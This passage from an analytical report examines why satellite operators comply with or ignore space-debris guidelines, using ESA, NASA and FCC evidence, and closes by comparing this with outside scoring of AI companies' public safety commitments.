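R is a satellite's yearly revenue as a share of its cost, r is the return investors could get elsewhere, and μ is the share of satellites that wear out each year. P is the yearly chance of a collision, and τ is any fee for using the orbit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that R is 30%, r is 5%, μ is 20% (satellites last five years), P is 1%, and τ is zero. That leaves a profit of 4%, so more operators launch until falling revenue or rising collision risk eliminates the profit.

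Each operator considers the risk to its own satellite but not the risk that its satellite adds for others, so the orbit ends up with more satellites than is best for operators as a group. Charging operators for the added risk can correct this. The model doesn't explain disposal, because Rao and colleagues set the share of operators that comply as an input, with a default of 100%. But the same reasoning suggests that the incentive to dispose is even weaker than the incentive to limit launches. An operator loses revenue when a collision destroys its working satellite, but a dead satellite earns none, and most of the harm from a collision falls on others.

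### A decision rule

The incentives can be combined in one condition. An operator complies when

C ≤ B + q × L

C is the cost of complying and B is the operator's private benefit. The expected penalty is q × L, where q is the chance that others notice a failure and hold the operator responsible, and L is what the operator would then lose, including reputation as well as fines. Reesman and colleagues argue that a good record can bring an operator investment, favourable coverage and government support, and that a bad one can lose it both money and standing.

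All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Geostationary operator | Low-orbit operator |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of disposal (C) | $5 million | $4 million |
| Private benefit (B) | $3 million | $0.1 million |
| Chance of being held responsible (q) | 50% | 20% |
| Loss if held responsible (L) | $8 million | $2 million |
| Benefit plus expected penalty | $7 million | $0.5 million |
| Decision | Clear the satellite | Leave it |

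The geostationary operator complies even though disposal costs it more, because it gains more from complying and would lose more by not complying. Penalties alone would change the low-orbit operator's decision only if they raised its loss from $2 million to $19.5 million. If others were certain to hold it responsible, a loss of $3.9 million would be enough.

The low-orbit operator may also have a cheaper way to comply. Suppose it could fly at 500 km instead of 900 km and lose only $0.3 million through poorer coverage. That is less than $0.5 million, so it would choose the lower orbit and count as naturally compliant without caring any more about debris than before. This may be why so much of the improvement in low orbit has come from the choice of altitude and so little from end-of-mission manoeuvres.

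The rule predicts whether an operator will try to comply, not whether it will succeed. The operator also has to choose compliance twice, first when it decides whether to build the satellite with an engine and spare fuel, and again years later when it decides whether to use that fuel for disposal or for a few more months of service. An operator that sincerely planned to comply can change its mind if the satellite is still earning money.

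### Other contrasts

If operators take more care with valuable satellites, heavy satellites should have a better record than light ones. ESA's figures allow a rough test. Some satellites orbit too high to meet the 25-year limit unless they move. The share of these that moved at all, even if not far enough, shows how often operators tried to comply. The table covers missions that ended since 2020.

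| Mass | Tried to comply | Made no attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 kg | 0% | 100% |
| 10 to 100 kg | 6% | 94% |
| 100 to 1,000 kg | 18% | 82% |
| Over 1,000 kg | 20% | 80% |

Counting controlled re-entries as attempts would raise the share that tried to 33% for the heaviest satellites.

Operators attempt disposal more often for heavier satellites. The satellites' value could explain this, but their equipment could explain it equally well. Iacomino and colleagues note that very small satellites have little room for engines or fuel, and that no mature disposal technology exists for them. Most operators of the heaviest satellites still made no attempt, although these satellites are presumably among the most expensive objects in low orbit. Owners have a reason to steer a valuable satellite away from debris while it works. Once it has retired, they benefit from removing it only if they have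 other satellites nearby or plan to reuse the orbit. Heavy satellites can also be more expensive to dispose of safely, because they may need a controlled re-entry.

The lightest satellites now nearly always meet the limit, but they once did worse. One in five CubeSats (small satellites built to a standard size) launched between 2003 and 2014 would break the 25-year rule, according to a 2015 NASA report cited by Reesman and colleagues.

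Constellations are a better test of private benefit. A company with hundreds of satellites at one altitude bears much of the harm from any dead satellite it leaves there, so it should benefit more from disposal than an operator with a single satellite. Spare satellites reduce this benefit because they make each loss less disruptive.

The record mostly supports the first prediction. About half of all mid-sized satellites that retired since 2020 moved out of orbits that already met the 25-year limit, and constellations dominate that group. The 25-year rule didn't require these manoeuvres, but a fleet owner's interest in keeping its own altitude clear can explain them. There are other possible explanations. Starlink and OneWeb use electric thrusters, which Iacomino and colleagues say help them aim for far shorter stays than 25 years, and large fleets attract more attention from regulators and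 the public. The evidence also comes mainly from low orbits, where leaving early costs operators little. A sharper test would be how reliably companies clear fleets from above 1,000 km, where drag is of little help.

Comparing commercial, civil and defence missions tells us less. Using ESA's 2022 figures for missions that ended after 2000, Iacomino and colleagues found that the share of non-compliant satellites remained high in all three groups. This suggests that the pressure to make a profit isn't the main obstacle, since civil agencies would then do clearly better than companies. Civil and defence operators don't sell their services, but they too would rather use their remaining fuel for extra months of observations than for disposal. NASA's compliance rate of about 96% for its own missions suggests that an organisation's internal policy can matter more than its sector. The comparison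 has become even harder since 2020 because so many commercial satellites belong to constellations in low orbits.

### When high compliance means an easy rule

High compliance may mean that a rule changed what people did, or that it required little of them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that international agreements often have good compliance records because they require little. They imagine a school board member who counts the mistakes at school concerts and finds that orchestras make no more of them after a cut in rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments also choose what they commit to, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break.

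Downs and colleagues define the depth of an agreement as how far it requires members to depart from what they would have done without it. Members usually have more to gain by cheating on a deeper agreement, so it takes a heavier punishment to deter them. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% will hold if each country responds to cheating by abandoning the treaty for two rounds. Even if cheating ended the treaty permanently, the largest cut that would hold is about 37%.

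The evidence comes from treaties on weapons, trade and the environment. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals under the Montreal Protocol, for example, came before governments had ratified it. In world trade and European integration, where rules did become more demanding over time, governments also strengthened enforcement.

Compliance with the debris guidelines falls as the cost of complying rises. Below about 600 km, the 25-year rule requires no action, and compliance is nearly automatic. In geostationary orbit, the guidelines require three months' worth of fuel, and most operators comply. In the upper part of low Earth orbit, an operator may need a lot of fuel and an engine it would not otherwise buy, and few comply. Undseth and colleagues report a similar pattern in environmental policy, where firms join voluntary schemes when the required steps save them money or improve their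 image, but the effect on pollution is generally modest.

The geostationary guideline is still useful because it gives operators who are willing to raise their satellites a common formula for how far to go. Undseth and colleagues also credit voluntary schemes with spreading information and building consensus, which compliance rates don't measure.

A stricter rule can leave more objects in orbit than a looser one if fewer operators comply with it. Kratos' *Payloads Clearance in Low Earth Orbit*, an article from an American space and defence company, compares a five-year limit to lowering a speed limit that many drivers already exceed. In simulations by Iacomino and colleagues, a five-year limit with 60% compliance led to about 11% more objects and 5% more collisions than a 25-year limit with 80% compliance. The stricter rule did as well or slightly better at first, but the satellites abandoned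 by the other 40% eventually outweighed the faster removal of the rest. The result depends on the assumed drop in compliance, which nobody has measured.

### Failed attempts and no attempt

Downs and colleagues were answering what they call the "managerial" school, whose leading members include the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes. This school holds that countries generally keep their agreements. When they don't, it is usually because a treaty is ambiguous, a government lacks the means to comply, or social and economic conditions have changed, and seldom because a country deliberately chose to cheat. The school therefore considers punishment costly and ill-suited to the problem, and warns that it may set off a cycle of retaliation. It prefers technical and financial help, better ways to settle disputes, and more openness about what each country is doing.

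Both sides cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but they discharged 3 to 30 times the legal limit. In 1978 governments began requiring separate ballast tanks instead, and nearly all owners installed them despite the expense. The managerial school argues that owners complied because it was easy to see whether a ship had the tanks. Downs and colleagues reply that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day.

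If satellite operators lack the means to comply, we would expect many to try to dispose of their satellites and fail. If disposal isn't worth the cost to them, we would expect most not to try. Frey and Lemmens published figures that separate failed attempts from cases where no attempt was made, again leaving out objects that met the limit without acting. The last column is calculated from the others.

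| Group | Succeeded | Fell short | No attempt | Success among those that tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-orbit satellites, retired 2006–2015 | 6.7% | 10.4% | 82.9% | 39% |
| Low-orbit rocket stages, 2007–2016 | 43.9% | 13.6% | 42.6% | 76% |
| Geostationary satellites, retired 2007–2016 | 66.1% | 23.2% | 10.7% | 74% |

The overall success rate for satellites in geostationary orbit was about ten times that for satellites in low orbit. Geostationary operators attempted the manoeuvre about five times as often, and their attempts succeeded about twice as often, so most of the gap came from how often operators tried.

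The managerial school better explains the failures in geostationary orbit, since operators had tried to comply in about two-thirds of them. In low orbit, operators had tried in only 11% of failures. ESA's newer figures for satellites over 100 kg show about the same share, so the low share isn't limited to older missions.

Rocket stages support the explanation based on cost. Stages and satellites pass through the same region and fall under the same 25-year rule, but stage operators tried to comply more than three times as often as satellite operators. A stage finishes its work just after its engine has been running, and its operator gives up no future revenue by bringing it down.

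But many of the operators that made no attempt may have been unable to make one. According to Frey and Lemmens, only about a third of the satellites that retired between 2000 and 2015 had shown that they could control their orbits. If the same was true of the low-orbit satellites that needed to move, which is only a guess, then operators could have tried to move about 33 in every 100 and did try to move 17. They would then have made an attempt with about half of the satellites they could control, a much better record than the table suggests.

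Other evidence suggests that having an engine isn't enough to ensure compliance. Undseth and colleagues report that only about 20% of French-licensed low-orbit satellites that retired between 2000 and 2015 and could change their orbits made a disposal manoeuvre, though some may not have needed to. The master's thesis behind Schild and Noomen's study of Sun-synchronous orbits found no large difference in compliance between satellites that could manoeuvre and those that couldn't.

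A missing engine is also hard to classify. It reflects a lack of means when a university's satellite shares a rocket and has to go to the main customer's orbit. But a company that could have afforded an engine or chosen a lower orbit made a decision about cost, years before the satellite retired.

The low-orbit guideline was more loosely worded than the geostationary one, which may also have lowered compliance. But the 25-year limit is easy to understand, so vague wording is unlikely to explain why more than 80% of the satellites that needed to move never did.

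On balance, the debris data support Downs and colleagues' explanation of why compliance is high in some orbits and low in others, and the managerial school's explanation of why operators who try sometimes fail. The data provide less evidence on whether deeper cooperation requires punishment, because few operators in any of these groups faced much of it. Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. Electric thrusters and the move to lower orbits are changes of that kind.

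### Why these comparisons can't isolate one cause

Geostationary and low-orbit operators differ in almost every way that might affect compliance. Geostationary satellites need less fuel for disposal, already carry engines, earn more and last longer. Few of them retire each year, so each failure to comply is conspicuous. The guideline for them is more precise, and the licensing rules and the quality of tracking differ too. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap in compliance, but because they occur together, the comparison can't show how much each one contributes.

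The other comparisons have the same problem, because the groups differ in more than cost or private benefit. Heavy satellites are more likely to have engines, but they are also more dangerous when they fall. Constellation operators have a private interest in clean orbits, but they also use newer technology, fly at lower altitudes and face closer scrutiny. Rocket stages are cheap to dispose of, but most belong to companies that launch often and can practise disposing of them.

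Operators also choose their own orbits. If the more careful ones tend to choose low orbits, some of the apparent effect of cost is due to a difference in attitude.

Cost and private benefit remain the most plausible common explanation because they fit most of the contrasts. Satellite value alone doesn't explain compliance for heavy satellites, and poor data on risk doesn't explain it for geostationary ones. Stronger evidence would come from comparing the same operator's compliance in two orbits, which ESA's anonymous figures don't allow, or compliance for the same kind of satellite before and after a change in price.

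## What public tracking and legal duties added

Operators may also comply because outsiders are watching or because a government requires it. Public tracking with little else behind it has not been enough to secure wide compliance. The US military has shared its catalogue of tracked objects with the public for decades, yet for most of that time operators never attempted a manoeuvre for the great majority of low-orbit satellites that needed one to meet the 25-year rule.

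### What tracking leaves out

A catalogue puts pressure on an operator only if somebody works out which objects break the guidelines and names their owners. ESA deliberately omits the owners from its yearly report, so if an operator abandons all its satellites, the report shows only a slightly lower worldwide compliance rate.

Ownership is public information. A UN convention requires states to keep registers of what they launch and to share the information, and ESA notes that states now register objects sooner and are filling old gaps. Someone could match those registers with the tracking data and rank operators by their compliance record, but this takes specialist skill and isn't part of the guidelines.

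Tracing damage to its source is harder than tracing a satellite to its owner. At the end of 2025, about a quarter of the objects in ESA's count (11,087 of 44,964) had no known origin. Nearly all of these were in high or elongated orbits. Only 45 of the 25,060 objects that stay within low Earth orbit had no known origin, so trackers can usually tell where a large piece of debris there came from.

But most harmful debris is too small to track. NASA OIG put the number of marble-sized pieces, big enough to damage a spacecraft, at more than 500,000. If one of them disables a satellite, the owner may never learn the cause, and Undseth and colleagues add that some owners choose not to report such failures. This makes legal claims difficult, because under the 1972 Liability Convention a launching state pays for damage in orbit only if it was at fault. The victim therefore has to identify the object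 and show negligence. The only claim a state has brought under the convention concerned a Soviet satellite that fell on Canada in 1978.

The delay between cause and harm weakens accountability further. In April 2025 the International Space Station climbed about half a kilometre to avoid a piece of debris. NASA reported in its debris newsletter that the piece appears to be associated with a Chinese rocket stage launched 20 years earlier. A company that abandons a satellite today can expect any fragments to cause problems for other people long after its present managers have left.

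Passivation is even harder to check. Venting fuel can be seen, even if it looks like an ordinary manoeuvre, but discharging a battery doesn't change the orbit. ESA acknowledges this limit and publishes no passivation rate.

### Break-ups as indirect evidence on passivation

The closest substitute is the record of break-ups, which passivation is meant to prevent. By the end of 2025, ESA had confirmed 661 break-ups since the start of the space age. The table compares that whole period with recent years.

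| | Whole space age | Recent years |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental break-ups per year | 9.3 | 9.8 (last 20 years) |
| Break-ups per year in which half the fragments stay up for over ten years | 2.3 | 1.5 (last 20 years) |
| Median time from launch to break-up | 1 year | 5.2 years (last 20 years) |
| Share caused by propulsion faults | 28% | 43% (last 10 years) |
| Share caused by electrical faults, mostly in batteries | 5% | 8% (last 10 years) |
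| Share that were deliberate | 9% | 2% (last 10 years) |

The yearly number of accidental break-ups has barely changed, although far more satellites and stages are in orbit than in earlier decades. The average object must therefore be less likely to break up, as we would expect from better passivation. Break-ups with long-lasting fragments have also become rarer, but the move to lower orbits, where fragments fall sooner, could explain that equally well.

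Passivation should prevent most propulsion and battery explosions, yet these two categories account for about half of recent break-ups. Propulsion break-ups have risen in number as well as share. ESA's percentages imply nearly four a year over the past decade, compared with an average of fewer than three a year since 1957.

The timing also suggests that many operators left energy on board. A rocket stage finishes its work within hours or days, so one that explodes five years later spent almost all of that time as debris. But *Another satellite breakup raises concerns about space junk* (Whitt, 2026) reported that Meteor 2-7, a Soviet weather satellite from the early 1980s, broke up in October 2026. The satellite was two decades older than the IADC guidelines. Current break-ups therefore partly reflect old designs, and a failure to passivate an object today may not cause a break-up until the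 2030s.

The second stages of American Delta rockets kept exploding until their operators began burning off leftover propellant in 1981. Europe's Ariane upper stages had a similar problem, and their operators began passivating them in 1990. Both changes came before the IADC existed. The repeated breakups showed engineers that the fault lay in their own rocket, and they had a practical remedy.

The same kind of evidence hasn't solved the problem with China's Long March 6A. Payload's *China's Long March 6A Leaves Behind 300 Pieces of Debris* lists several earlier incidents with the rocket's upper stage that outside observers had spotted and made public. ESA now puts these break-ups in their own category and assumes the propulsion system causes them. They happen soon after launch, so the stage may fail before anyone could have made it safe, and better passivation might not fully solve the problem.

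Of the 1.5 break-ups a year that leave long-lasting fragments, only 0.4 remain once ESA excludes unexplained events and designs with known problems. A handful of manufacturers could therefore prevent much of the lasting damage by fixing these repeated faults.

### Breaches in plain view

Anti-satellite tests are the most conspicuous breaches. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites, Fengyun-1C, with a missile. Russia did the same to Cosmos 1408 in November 2021. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, singles out the debris clouds from these two tests. The IADC guidelines already advised against deliberately destroying satellites where the debris would last, and China's space agency was a member of the IADC.

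The Russian test took place at a much lower altitude than the Chinese one, and many of its fragments soon fell. ESA attributes a 2022 spike in re-entering debris to it. Fragments of Fengyun-1C, the satellite China destroyed, still had their own category in ESA's chart of close approaches for 2025, 18 years after the test.

Neither country faced a penalty. The main response came from other governments. In April 2022 the United States pledged to conduct no more destructive missile tests against satellites, and more than 30 countries later made the same promise. That December, 155 states voted for a UN resolution calling for such pledges, while China and Russia voted against it. Publicity helped produce a new norm, but the two countries whose tests had caused the most concern didn't accept it.

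The fall in deliberate break-ups, from 9% to 2% of the total, isn't good evidence for the norm either. The 9% figure includes Soviet spy satellites that routinely self-destructed at the end of their missions.

Abandoning rocket stages in orbit is a less dramatic but more common breach. Breaking Defense's *China dumping more rocket bodies in space, endangering low Earth orbit satellites* (2026) reports a count by LeoLabs, a company that tracks objects with its own radars. Between January 2021 and January 2025, China left 51 stages above 650 km, or 86% of the world total, while the United States left four and Russia left one. The mass of Chinese stages at those heights rose from 98 to 305 tonnes.

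Darren McKnight, who wrote the LeoLabs analysis, attributes much of the jump in mass to China's use of larger rockets. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space security organization, points to launches for Qianfan, a Chinese rival to Starlink that flies between 800 and 1,160 km. Qianfan had only just reached 200 of a planned 15,000 satellites, so many more launches are due. De Selding, in *US-China relations may be the biggest near-term threat*, quotes McKnight's finding that the mass of stages left in low orbit each year now exceeds the annual amount from more than 20 years ago.

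China told a UN subcommittee in June 2026 that it follows the 25-year rule, as its own laws require. The LeoLabs count appears to conflict with that claim, although height alone doesn't prove a breach in every case, and most Long March 2 stages do meet the limit. Lack of technology isn't a convincing excuse for the stages that don't, because other operators bound for the same heights leave the rocket stage in a lower orbit, from which it soon falls, and the satellites use their own engines to climb the rest of the way.

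Observers can agree on what happened in orbit and still disagree about why. Stone (2026), in *Cross the sea by deceiving the sky*, asks whether China could be exploiting repeated break-ups as part of a military strategy, but concedes that engineering failure or poor passivation may be the correct explanation. Tracking data can't test this hypothesis about motive. Sometimes nobody intended the outcome. Tangermann (2026), in *China Deploys Rare Type of Space Junk That Pollutes Orbit*, describes a Chinese spacecraft that failed in an unusual orbit and will stay there for hundreds of years.

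These cases help explain why tracking alone has achieved so little. Observers could identify the country responsible for each missile test or abandoned stage almost at once, but that country lost little as a result. In the decision rule described earlier, better tracking raises q, the chance of being held responsible, but not L, the loss that follows.

### Internal rules at NASA and ESA

A space agency can also make the guidelines compulsory for its own missions. NASA has had debris guidelines since 1995, seven years before the IADC published its own. Each project has to submit a debris assessment and an end-of-mission plan, which the agency's safety office evaluates. The evaluation takes place while engineers can still add fuel or choose a lower orbit, whereas tracking reveals a poor decision only years later, when nobody can correct it.

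NASA's compliance rate of about 96% was so far above the worldwide average at the time that its internal requirements probably explain some of the gap. But NASA also differs from other operators in ways that would raise its compliance even without requirements. It helped develop the international guidelines, employs some of the leading debris experts and has more money than most satellite owners. Many of its missions may also fly low enough to comply through natural orbital decay.

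Enforcement wasn't especially strict. NASA's Office of Inspector General found that some projects submitted their debris documents nearly a year late, when cheap design changes might no longer have been possible. NASA's good record may therefore owe as much to shared engineering habits as to fear of failing a review.

ESA has had a debris policy since 2008 and tightened it in November 2023. It cut the time limit from 25 years to five and now requires a 90% probability of successful passivation, or 95% in geostationary orbit and in low orbits that would take more than 25 years to decay. Engineers from outside each project check its plans, and only ESA's Director General can approve an exception. *Status of ESA Missions Compliance and Evolution of Requirements* (Letizia, de Courson and colleagues, 2026) describes this process and its results so far.

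The reviewers can read design documents, so they can examine passivation plans that telescopes can't verify. From one review to the next, compliance trended downward for the rules on passivation and on accidental break-ups from internal causes. Compliance was below 50% on several other points, including how quickly operators respond to collision alerts and whether designers make a satellite easy to remove if it fails.

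The new policy technically covered every ESA project at once, but the agency phased in the details. An earlier paper by some of the same staff, Letizia, Ventura and colleagues, in *Lessons Learnt from the First 18 Months*, explains how:

- Projects at an early design stage have to meet all the new requirements. If the basic concept is already fixed, the manufacturer also estimates what the biggest changes would cost, to help ESA judge any request for an exception.
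- Projects with a more settled design keep the design rules they had agreed to. They follow the new rules on operations if ESA will be operating the spacecraft.
- Spacecraft that have passed their final review before launch face no new assessment until someone proposes to extend the mission.

This spared ESA many waivers for satellites that nobody could redesign. It also means several years will pass before most of the satellites ESA retires were designed under the five-year limit.

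Of the missions ESA reviewed in 2024, 59% aligned closely with the stricter policy, compared with 57% across all reviews up to January 2026. These percentages measure plans, so a mission can earn a good rating and still lose contact with its satellite ten years later. Some of the aligned missions were under no formal obligation to meet the new rules. ESA also expects to operate only 48% of the missions it reviewed in 2024. It can influence the design of the rest but can't directly monitor whether their operators follow the rules in orbit.

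The policy did not cause all of the alignment. Half the missions with settled designs already aligned closely, partly because the rules for their orbits had hardly changed and partly because large projects had anticipated the stricter rules. The few missions due to launch after 2030 all align with the new policy, which is encouraging, but alignment is easier to achieve in a plan than in practice.

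Some projects were slow to comply because they didn't know how to show compliance. ESA wrote the policy and requirements in eight months, but expected the handbook on how to verify them to take about 20 more months. Projects put off calculating how bright their satellites would appear to astronomers because ESA had supplied no tool for it, even though published methods existed. Small missions had difficulty because they usually share a rocket with other satellites, and few shared launches go to orbits that decay within five years.

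### Licence conditions in France and the United States

Governments can also bind private operators, usually through the licence a company needs to launch or use radio frequencies. France was early to do this. Its Space Operations Act, in force since December 2010, requires operators to obtain authorisation and follow technical rules. The rules issued in 2011 call for spacecraft in low orbit to make a controlled re-entry or, if that isn't possible, to leave that orbit within 25 years.

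The 20% disposal rate for French-licensed satellites is weak evidence of the act's effect. It covers satellites that retired between 2000 and 2015, and the act applied for only the last five of those 16 years. Most of the satellites that retired in those five years had launched before the act applied, so their owners had already decided how much fuel to carry. The 20% is best used as a baseline for satellites built under the act, many of which are retiring only this decade.

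In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses commercial satellites because they use radio frequencies. It has required applicants to submit debris plans since the mid-2000s. In September 2022 it cut the time limit in low orbit from 25 years to five for satellites launched after 29 September 2024. The limit also covers foreign-licensed satellites that serve American customers. The FCC said it would consider waivers case by case, such as for research missions.

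The rule has influenced some operators outside the FCC's jurisdiction. Letizia and colleagues report that some small European missions chose orbits that met the five-year limit before ESA adopted it, partly because American rules had changed. This is some of the best evidence that a legal duty changed behaviour, because it concerns a specific design choice and the people reviewing the missions gave the reason. But Letizia and colleagues don't say how many missions did this.

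The FCC issued its first debris fine in October 2023, against the television company Dish. In 2012 Dish had committed to retiring its geostationary satellite EchoStar-7 300 km above its working orbit. Ten years later it found that the satellite was almost out of fuel, and left it only about 122 km above that orbit, well inside the protected band. Dish admitted liability and paid $150,000.

That sum was small for an owner of geostationary satellites, probably much less than one satellite would earn in three months of service. The precedent may matter more. The licence had turned the company's own disposal plan into an obligation, and the FCC named the company that failed to meet it. An operator that will need more licences has a reason to stay on good terms with the FCC, which could make the effective penalty larger than the fine. Dish had tried to move its satellite but miscalculated the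 fuel, so the case doesn't show how the FCC would treat a company that made no attempt.

The FCC has since been rewriting its rules. In July 2026 it replaced Part 25, its satellite licensing framework, with Part 100. The aims were faster licensing and a greater focus on national security, according to *FCC Overhauls Space and Earth Station Licensing Rules* (Bennet, 2026). In September it exempted space activities from certain federal environmental rules, according to *FCC Continues Deregulation Push with Environmental Regulations and More Spectrum* (Jewett, 2026). The effect on debris will depend largely on how closely the agency examines disposal plans under the simpler procedure, because a five-year limit would mean much less if nobody checked whether an applicant's satellite could meet it.

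### What the comparisons can show

| Rule | Evidence so far | Why it can't isolate the effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's internal requirements | About 96% of missions complied, against 20–30% worldwide | NASA has more money, expertise and commitment than most operators |
| French law, in force since 2010 | About 20% of satellites able to manoeuvre did so at retirement, 2000–2015 | Most of the period came before the law |
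| FCC five-year limit | Some small missions adapted early, even in Europe | Few satellites launched under the limit have retired |
| ESA's 2023 policy | 57% of missions align closely | The figure measures plans, and many projects had already adapted |

The NASA figures compare an organisation that has a requirement with others that mostly don't. They show that high compliance is achievable, but not that the requirement caused it, because an agency that cares about debris is more likely both to impose strict rules on itself and to follow them. Comparing the same operators before and after a rule avoids this problem, but satellites take years to design and retire, and other things change in that time. Over the same years, electric thrusters became common and fleets moved to lower orbits, and either change could raise compliance without a new law.

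ESA's worldwide data can't yet show the effect of the five-year limit, because they cover satellites that retired up to the end of 2024, only three months after the FCC's limit began to apply to new launches. Nearly all the satellites ESA compared in its previous edition flew under the older 25-year limit. Compliance with the five-year limit was about ten percentage points lower than with the 25-year limit, which ESA took as a sign that stricter rules are attainable. The small difference shows that many of the satellites were already in low orbits, but it is little evidence of how operators above 600 km will respond.

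A law also needs someone willing to enforce it. China says its legislation requires compliance with the 25-year rule, yet its launch operators left dozens of stages in long-lived orbits. A commercial company in the United States needs the FCC's approval for its next satellites, whereas a state-owned launch company answers to the same government that wants the launches to go ahead.

The IADC guidelines are nonbinding, but many of the operators in ESA's figures had to follow some version of them as a condition of their licence. The FCC, for instance, licenses Starlink, the largest of the constellations that dominate the recent figures for mid-sized satellites. Some of the compliance that looks voluntary was therefore legally required, and worldwide compliance would probably have been lower under the guidelines alone.

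However, the guidelines made those laws easier to write. Space agencies had already agreed on a 25-year limit, which regulators could put into licences. Some of the laws' effect is therefore indirectly due to the guidelines.

Researchers could use the FCC's start date to try to separate the two. They could measure how disposal rates changed between satellites launched under FCC licences shortly before 29 September 2024 and those launched shortly after. They could then compare that change with the change among similar satellites at the same heights that other countries licensed and that don't serve American customers. Many small satellites last only two to five years, so the first useful results could arrive before 2030. Researchers would have to compile their own record of which government licensed each satellite.

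## Scores of AI companies' public disclosures

Outsiders who want to know whether an AI company kept its safety promises mostly grade what it has published, because no surveillance network tracks what happens inside the company. Some of these grades are percentages, like ESA's compliance rates, but they depend on what the company chose to publish. ESA can see where a satellite went even if its owner publishes nothing.

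### How the White House commitments were graded

Wang and colleagues graded all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. The eight promises were worded too loosely to grade directly, so they split them into 30 indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text. Red-teaming, for example, became three indicators: whether the company tests its models internally, whether it brings in outside experts, and whether the tests cover every kind of risk on the White House's list.

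A company earned one point for an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what the excerpt describes, and zero otherwise. Wang and colleagues used documents available by the end of 2024 and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because each company then controls its own score. They searched blogs, technical reports and policies by hand, then used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed.

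Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. Some of that agreement was luck, since two people who each award points at random half the time will agree on half of them. A standard correction for luck is:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. With p_o = 0.756 and p_e = 0.5, κ is about 0.51, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The scorers initially disagreed on about seven of the 30 indicators per company on average, so a gap of one or two points between companies means little.

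The average score was 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, one indicator ahead of Anthropic at 80%, followed by Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models. They averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher (69%) than those that signed that September (45%). Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the July group's existing business better. If so, part of that group's lead resembles natural compliance among satellites.

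### Results by commitment

| Commitment | Average score | Companies with full marks | Companies with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI content | 92% | 14 | 1 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 1 | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 1 | 0 |
| Information sharing | 53% | 2 | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 2 | 6 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 0 | 5 |
| Outside reports of flaws | 34% | 3 | 8 |
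| Security of model weights | 17% | 0 | 11 |

The figures for model weights give Palantir a zero, as the published abstract does. A table in the longer version by Wang and colleagues gives Palantir full marks, which would raise the average to 23% and leave ten companies at zero.

Marking AI content and public reporting score near the top and the security of model weights near the bottom, as would be expected if companies mainly keep promises that are easy to keep and visible. The same pattern appears within single commitments. All 16 companies earned the point for belonging to an information-sharing forum, since joining a US government consortium was enough, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government. All 16 also described what their models can do, which helps advertise them, but only five reported safety evaluations.

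Bounties for reporting flaws don't fit the pattern. A company has to advertise a bounty for it to work, and paying one costs little compared with training a model, yet eight companies scored zero on this commitment. Wang and colleagues link the result to earlier research that found company policies discourage outside testing, partly because researchers fear legal action. A bounty also invites strangers to find embarrassing faults, so the company may lose more than the prize money.

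Another exception is helping citizens understand AI, which seems inexpensive and good for a company's image, but no company earned the point for it. Red-teaming is the opposite kind of exception, because it takes a lot of expert time but OpenAI and Anthropic both got full marks for it. Testing also helps a company improve its product, and this benefit may outweigh the expense for companies with the most capable models.

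The scoring method exaggerates the gap between the top and bottom of the table. Companies that make no audio or images got full scores for marking AI content because they had nothing to mark. The eight companies that do make such content averaged 84%. Companies that largely don't develop models got zeros for security, rather than full scores, even though they had few model weights to protect.

### What a zero can mean

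Even if companies kept all eight promises equally well, the visible ones would score higher, because Wang and colleagues could count only what companies had published. Suppose that a share d of companies does what an indicator describes, and that a share s of those companies publishes evidence of it. If no company makes false claims, then:

score = d × s

The 17% score for model weights counts only the security measures that companies have disclosed, so the share of required measures actually in place could be anywhere from 17% to 100%. It is probably well above 17%, since companies have their own reasons to guard their weights and to keep the details secret.

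Satellite tracking data are also ambiguous, but much less so. Even for heavy satellites, the needed-action rate is known to be between 12% and 26%. ESA also knows how many satellites it is observing, whereas an outsider doesn't know how many dangerous models a company has tested or how many tests it ran without publishing the results.

Disclosure scores can also overstate compliance, because a company can earn full marks by describing a security programme that it runs badly or not at all. This is like grading satellite operators on their written disposal plans without checking their satellites' orbits.

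Some promises, however, can only be kept in public. A company that publishes no safety evaluations has not reported them, whatever it does in private, and a secret bounty can't attract outside researchers. The low scores for safety evaluations and bounties are therefore better evidence of broken promises than the much lower score for model weights. Still, some companies may not have been obliged to do either, because the commitments covered only new models above a certain level of capability, while Wang and colleagues graded every company's flagship model.

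### How many Seoul signatories published a framework

The promise made in Seoul to publish a frontier safety framework is also easy to check. The deadline was the next summit, on 10 February 2025, and ten of the 16 original signatories appear to have met it, counting xAI, which published a draft.

That number comes from two sources. In March, METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, listed twelve published frameworks, ten from original signatories and two from Magic and Nvidia, which had joined later. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, had graded the 16 original signatories nine days after the deadline and given six an F, which matches the number without a framework. It judged that ten of the 16 had missed some part of the promise, including Meta and xAI, which had both published something. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-.

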